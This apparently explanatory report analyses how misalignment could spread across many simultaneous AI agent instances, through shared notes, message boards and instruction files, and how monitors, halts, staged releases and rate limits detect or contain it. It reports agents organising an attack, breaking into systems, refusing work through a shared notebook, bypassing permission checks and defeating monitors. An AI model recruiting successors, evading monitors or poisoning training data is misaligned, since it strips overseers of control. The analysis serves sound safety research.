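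The July incident offers only partial support, as Anderson acknowledges. Agents mostly looked for other agents after getting stuck, which fits the account of formation, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were too ambitious. Anderson concedes that the swarm kept to an unambitious goal, and that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread better after accounting for the extra effort their holders make to spread them. The best evidence for selection is the rebuilt message board, but what survived there was probably a trained habit rather than a particular group's goal.

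The agents' methods did become more ambitious. Agents that began by asking for ideas ended up running research projects and attacking a company, all to pass a test. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. A group may therefore become more dangerous without any change in its members' final goals.

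Cotra is more alarmed than Anderson. Compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months leading agents would be able to establish a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until they controlled how it developed its future systems. But Cotra adds that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to carry out a long-term plan. After the first step in this scenario, almost every step depends on the one before it, and some have to wait for the company to build a better model. Many instances acting at once could establish the rogue deployment in a day, but the later steps would require a lasting goal, or at least a lasting project.

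Critics of the argument from recruitment reply that selection during deployment is much weaker than selection during training. Training puts a model through an enormous number of short episodes and adjusts its weights throughout. A note in a memory file goes through far fewer rounds of copying and alteration, especially if its advantage takes months to appear. Notes that spread quickly should crowd out ones that spread slowly. The same weights interpret every note, so a model with mild dispositions will tend to reinterpret a hostile message as something more harmless. On this view, if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, a collection of text files is unlikely to produce one.

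The difficulty with this reply is that deployment gives a model more reason to think ahead than training does. Almost nothing an instance does in a training episode matters once the episode ends, whereas a deployed agent may work for months on a project that later instances will take over. The first ambitious goal to appear in deployment might therefore last simply because the instance that had it took steps to preserve it. For present-day agents, whose memories are mostly text, the critics seem to have the better case. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideologies usually became milder as agents passed them on, even though the researchers had bred their payloads to spread. This evidence would be much weaker for future systems that keep learning from their work or store memories in a form people can't read.

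### How a brief event could last

A trigger that affects many instances at once might also create a lasting goal, if some of those instances record their stance where later instances will read it. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually acts on this only in small ways within its current job, but occasionally it leaves a note, in memory that persists across many tasks, encouraging future instances to care more about the issue. Over time, these notes could turn an occasional objection into a lasting aim strong enough to motivate secretly poisoning the next model's training data.

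When many instances are misaligned at once, it is much more likely that one of them will write the first of these notes. Writing one takes seconds, so an instance doesn't have to stay misaligned for long, and a single note in the right file may be enough. If 1,000 instances turn hostile for an hour, and each independently has a 0.3 percent chance of adding the stance to an instruction file that every agent in the company reads, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will do it. Removing the page that started the event would then not end it, because the file would now be a second broadcast trigger.

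The new instances still have to accept what they read. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a payload was far more infectious in an agent's standing instructions than in an ordinary file, and a warning in those instructions stopped it. Anthropic expects that a person would probably notice a large piece of unusual text that reached hundreds of its instances over a few days. When Redwood Research set out the argument, it called the whole risk speculative because nobody had yet seen a clear example. The July message board, which came later, preserved plans and methods after the agents that wrote them had stopped, but those plans were about beating a test.

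The stance also affects which instances would write such a note. An instance that wants a certain outcome in the world has a reason to recruit successors, while one that only wants to finish its own job does not. The second kind might still leave a practical tip, such as a way around a permission check, because agents routinely write notes of that kind. The next instance would inherit the shortcut but no goal, and might well take the shortcut for the normal way to do the job.

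## How a wide trigger is noticed, stopped or prevented

The more instances a trigger affects, the more chances people have to notice something odd, and this is the strongest reason to think that simultaneous misalignment is less dangerous than it sounds. For example, a hostile note in a shared instruction file could keep instances misaligned after the page that first triggered them was gone, but any employee who opened the file might see the note.

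### Hundreds of instances over a few days

Anthropic's April document on Claude Mythos Preview argues that if a large piece of misaligning information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. An instance working on the company's code that was misaligned by something it read could try to pass on its new aim by editing code, sending internal messages or asking employees to post something for it. Automated monitors or employees see all of these kinds of text. Anthropic thought instances were unlikely to get around this by writing in cipher, because recent models struggle to invent complex ciphers that a monitor can't read. A first attempt to spread the aim might also fail and still be noticed.

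If each instance that reads the triggering text has an independent 1 percent chance of leading a person to notice it, the chance that somebody notices is 26 percent with 30 instances and 95 percent with 300.

Anthropic said the argument helps only against attacks that take days and against damage that people can undo. It also said that information spreading outside the company, for instance between agents on the open internet, gets less monitoring. Anthropic considered that risk low for Mythos Preview because few people outside the company could use it. That reason has weakened since June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use.

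The argument is also weaker for broadcast triggers than for self-copying ones. An altered web page, for example, reaches each instance directly, so no instance has to send a suspicious message. The text may also look ordinary, like the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's outbreak, which read like advice on tone.

Detecting a problem doesn't always lead to stopping it. An OpenAI team saw some of its agents' notes in late May 2026, and an alert led responders to the agents' first message board on 27 June. The company didn't begin stopping runs until 19 July, by which time new agents had built another board. At Anthropic, monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but a second filter, which selects cases for people to read, didn't select either one.

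### From repeated attempts to detection

Anthropic's August report relies more heavily on repetition in its argument about reversible harm from the company's own use of its models. The report argues that a misaligned model would probably attempt harm more than once, and that many of its attempts would be monitored. Monitors would probably catch at least one, and the company would then repair the damage. For harm from customers' use, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", though it also thinks such harm is less likely to arise.

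The first step has a calculation behind it in the April document. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when p is 1/n. The chance that the model attacks either never or at least twice is then

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

This is 56 percent for three opportunities and approaches 63 percent as n grows. Any other value of p makes it higher. (Anthropic's footnote omits the first "1 −", but its percentages are right.)

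The 63 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because more than half of it is the chance of no attack at all. With a large number of opportunities, the possibilities are as follows:

| Average number of attacks | None | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Anthropic's calculation uses the second row. At that rate, a model that attacks at all has a 58 percent chance of attacking exactly once. At the rate in the first row, the chance is 95 percent. So one attack makes a second likely only if the model attacks fairly often. A model that rarely attacks is still reassuring, because it will probably never attack.

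The bottom row applies when a shared trigger appears. If 1,000 instances read the trigger and a tenth act on it, there will be about 100 attacks, and the chance of fewer than two is negligible. This makes detection more likely, but the attacks may all be over before anyone responds.

Suppose a company's monitor has an 80 percent chance of catching each attack, and a person reads its warnings the next day. If 100 attacks came a week apart, the company would probably catch the first or second and could fix the cause before the rest. If all 100 came in one morning, they would be over before anyone read the roughly 80 warnings. The company could still change stolen passwords or restore deleted files, but it couldn't make a published secret private again.

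The figure of 80 warnings also assumes that the monitor catches or misses each attack independently. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitors. The current version held up well against most of the staff member's strategies but almost never caught the best one. If 1,000 instances all did the same thing, the monitor might therefore raise nearly 1,000 warnings or almost none. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover the monitors' weak points without being told.

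Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi gives another reason to doubt the argument from repetition. He says Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so a serious attempt might not stand out. He also points to the cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins from those tests in a review that it began only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that review missed another break-in from January, which Anthropic found in August after assembling transcripts for METR. By the end of August, Anthropic had improved its containment and monitoring.

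### Sixteen hours and 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If 1,000 instances each took 60 actions an hour, they would take up to about 580 actions in that time. That pace is plausible. The Claude runs that broke into real systems lasted 10 to 34 hours, and one of them took about 1,400 actions, so it averaged between 41 and 140 an hour.

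| Period | Length | Actions by 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt, from the order to the stop | 35 seconds | About 580 |
| Grok's outbreak in July 2025 | 16 hours | 960,000 |
| Refusals in Anthropic's notebook, before anyone noticed | 3 days | 4.3 million |
| OpenAI's main July message board, from its first post (8 July) to the first halts (19 July) | About 11 days | About 16 million |

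The last column only converts the delays to a common scale, since the real events involved different numbers of instances. The 35 seconds in the first row start when somebody orders a halt, while the periods in the other rows start when the trouble begins.

If it takes an hour to notice a problem and ten minutes to decide what to do, the 1,000 instances will take 70,000 actions before anyone gives the order to halt. The 35 seconds it then takes to halt them add less than 1 percent. A faster halt would hardly help, but noticing the problem in five minutes instead of an hour would prevent more than three quarters of the actions.

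How much harm the instances do before they are halted depends on how many steps the harm takes. Sending a password to an outside address may take one action, so all 1,000 instances could do it within about a minute of reading the trigger. A plan that needs ten hours of sequential work gives the company about that long to react, because adding instances can't shorten the work. Halts are therefore most useful against long sequential plans.

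Human review is currently much slower than a halt. In April, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from those flagged by their automated monitoring. At that pace, warnings from a one-hour event could go unread for days, unless an employee happened to see the problem directly.

Anderson believes that all current monitoring systems examine each agent's record separately. If so, a thousand similar warnings might look no more urgent than one unless somebody counts them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic. If it checked 10,000 records an hour and the flags were independent, it would normally raise about 100 flags an hour and rarely more than 130. A trigger that added another 100 would be obvious within the hour, even if nobody knew which flags were genuine. In practice, harmless flags also come in clusters, for example when a team starts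 using a new tool, so an alarm based on counting would need a higher threshold.

A monitor may also raise no alarm because it is broken. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August document, describes a classifier that was supposed to detect biological weapons risks in a system for collecting contractors' feedback. A setting intended for internal testing stopped the classifier from blocking anything and from recording what it would have blocked. The fault lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, on a system that handled about 133 million conversations. A later search found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help.

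The commentary recommends regularly feeding known violations into monitoring systems to check that the systems still react. Anthropic had tried a small version of this by April, putting five staged transcripts into a day's flagged traffic. The second filter passed on four of them.

### Limiting how many instances read a trigger

A company can limit the reach of a bad system prompt by releasing changes in stages. It might give a new prompt to 1 percent of conversations, check the replies, and extend the change only if it finds no problems. If the prompt makes one reply in 1,000 hateful, a sample of 3,000 replies has a 95 percent chance of including at least one hateful reply. In a product that produces a million replies an hour, the 1 percent of conversations with the new prompt would yield that sample in about 18 minutes.

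Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well staged release works for prompts. A short trial would miss a fault that appears only in rare conversations or after some later event, and it would catch other faults only if somebody recognised the bad replies. Staged release would also delay urgent corrections, such as the lines xAI added to stop Grok 4 from giving its surname as Hitler. Letting staff skip the stages when they restore an earlier prompt could be risky, because the July outbreak began when xAI restored instructions it had stopped using.

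Giving agents separate workspaces limits the spread of misalignment between them, but doesn't protect them from a page they all read. OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared package server. If each agent had used its own copy of the server, they couldn't have passed messages through it.

Separating agents may make them less useful, but it is unclear by how much. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, on the code that both groups examined, agents with a shared forum needed about as much computation per flaw as separate agents. But agents that write one program together can't work in complete isolation.

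A milder measure is to stop agents from editing their own standing instructions. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, payloads were much more infectious in those instructions than in other files.

Shared files are also useful evidence. Anthropic's staff discovered the refusals because the agents had written them in a notebook. Agents that reached the same decision separately, without writing it down, would have been harder to detect.

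### Changing how instances respond

Running several models limits how many instances respond to one trigger, but it also makes it more likely that the trigger works on at least one model. Suppose a trigger has a 10 percent chance of working on any given model, independently of the others. A company that uses only one model has a 10 percent chance that all its instances are vulnerable. If it divides the work among four models, the chance that all four are vulnerable falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is vulnerable rises to 34 percent.

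That trade-off is good against harms that need most of the instances at once, such as overloading a service. Four models are worse than one against a harm that needs only one success, such as stealing a model's weights, if each model has the access to do it. Real models also share some weaknesses, so the benefit is smaller than in the example, and the company has to test every additional model.

Adding a warning to the prompt takes much less work. The best evidence for this defence comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, where a warning paragraph stopped payloads from spreading. But an instruction can lose influence as a job goes on, as a reminder did in Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, so long-running agents may need the warning repeatedly.

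Companies can also train models to resist other agents, but this can have side effects. Anderson reports that when Anthropic did so, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the resistance training together with training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. An agent that resists outside influence may also become harder for its operators to correct.

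### Monitors from another model family

Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Companies usually use a different model, but from the same family. In April, for example, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview.

The error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how much it helps to use a monitor from a different model family. Suppose an agent and its monitor each fail on one job in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one job in a million. With the correlation of 0.68 found between copies of one model, both would fail on about 680 jobs in a million, and with the 0.40 found between families, on about 400. Changing families would therefore prevent about two fifths of the joint failures, but there would still be about 400 times as many as if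 the failures were independent. These correlations come from small models answering questions, so they may be quite wrong for misalignment.

Judging by Bhardwaj and colleagues' results, combining two different models from the same company may also work nearly as well as combining two from different companies. A model from a different family should help more against a trigger that depends on particular weights, such as a planted backdoor or the numbers in the *Thought Virus* experiment, provided its developer didn't train on the same poisoned data.

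A monitor might also deliberately protect copies of itself. Anthropic built several small tests in which a model monitored another instance of itself and might have been inclined to overlook that instance's misconduct. Anthropic saw nothing concerning but acknowledged that the scenarios were probably not very realistic.

What a monitor reads may matter as much as who made it. A monitor that reads an agent's whole context also reads the trigger. One of Anthropic's two main monitors reads only what the agent writes, so text from a hostile web page can't reach it unless the agent copies that text. This monitor flagged 96 percent of the records in a set of test conversations chosen for stealth, but 72 percent of a set of single artificial outputs. It has less information than a monitor that reads the whole context, which is a reason to use both.

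Using another company's model as a monitor may require sending it confidential code and internal messages. A company could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but such a model would probably be weaker than the agents it monitored.

### Halts and limits on speed

A central halt works whatever the trigger was, so staff can use it before they understand the cause. But it also stops every harmless instance the order covers. If false alarms are common, staff will hesitate to interrupt thousands of jobs, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that the test didn't need to stop. An automatic halt would avoid that hesitation but would turn each false alarm into an outage. A company also can't halt copies of a model on computers it doesn't control.

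Some controls work before anyone notices a problem. Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave its sensitive systems, partly to make stealing model weights slow and easy to notice. If such a limit allowed 100 gigabytes an hour in total, sending out a two-terabyte file would take 20 hours, however many instances took part. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, and people review most of the important code used in model development before it enters the shared codebase.

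Fixed limits and human approval suit a shared trigger well, because adding instances doesn't raise a limit or speed up a reviewer. A thousand strange requests for approval would also be hard to miss. But approval takes time, and companies use agents largely to save time. Reviewers with a long queue may also start approving requests without reading them properly. These controls therefore make most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

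### What company risk reports cover

In May 2026, Redwood Research compared how five companies' documents about specific models dealt with misalignment that spreads during deployment. Only Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview discussed it explicitly. Meta's report on Muse Spark gave an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model but didn't mention spread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included relevant evidence about monitoring but no substantive analysis of loss of control. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 had no such analysis either.

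Redwood Research largely agreed with Anthropic's assessment but thought it had too little influence on the document's conclusions, because no later section referred to it. Redwood suggested adding a separate risk pathway for spread between instances. It also wanted the overall assessment to cover possible changes in a model's motives during deployment, instead of relying on the assumption that they stay the same.

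Anthropic's February report already had a section on the subject. The August report still has no separate pathway for spread, but it lists among its limitations that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. It also raises the overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because recent cybersecurity incidents had increased uncertainty.

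Anderson finds Anthropic's assessments of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks the company underestimates very widespread correlated failures in the places where they would matter most. Anderson also expects many of Anthropic's arguments to weaken as models become more capable and companies train more of them to work in groups.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that it didn't change its conclusions. Such a review can test Anthropic's reasoning, but it can't independently establish whether the monitors work as described.

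Redwood Research also anticipated that companies might argue in future reports that, since earlier deployments showed no attempts at spread, the next one, with a somewhat more capable model, probably won't either. It doubted that this would remain true for long. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a refusal had passed between its agents through a shared notebook, and OpenAI described how its agents had used a message board to organise an attack, so neither company can now say it has seen nothing of the kind.
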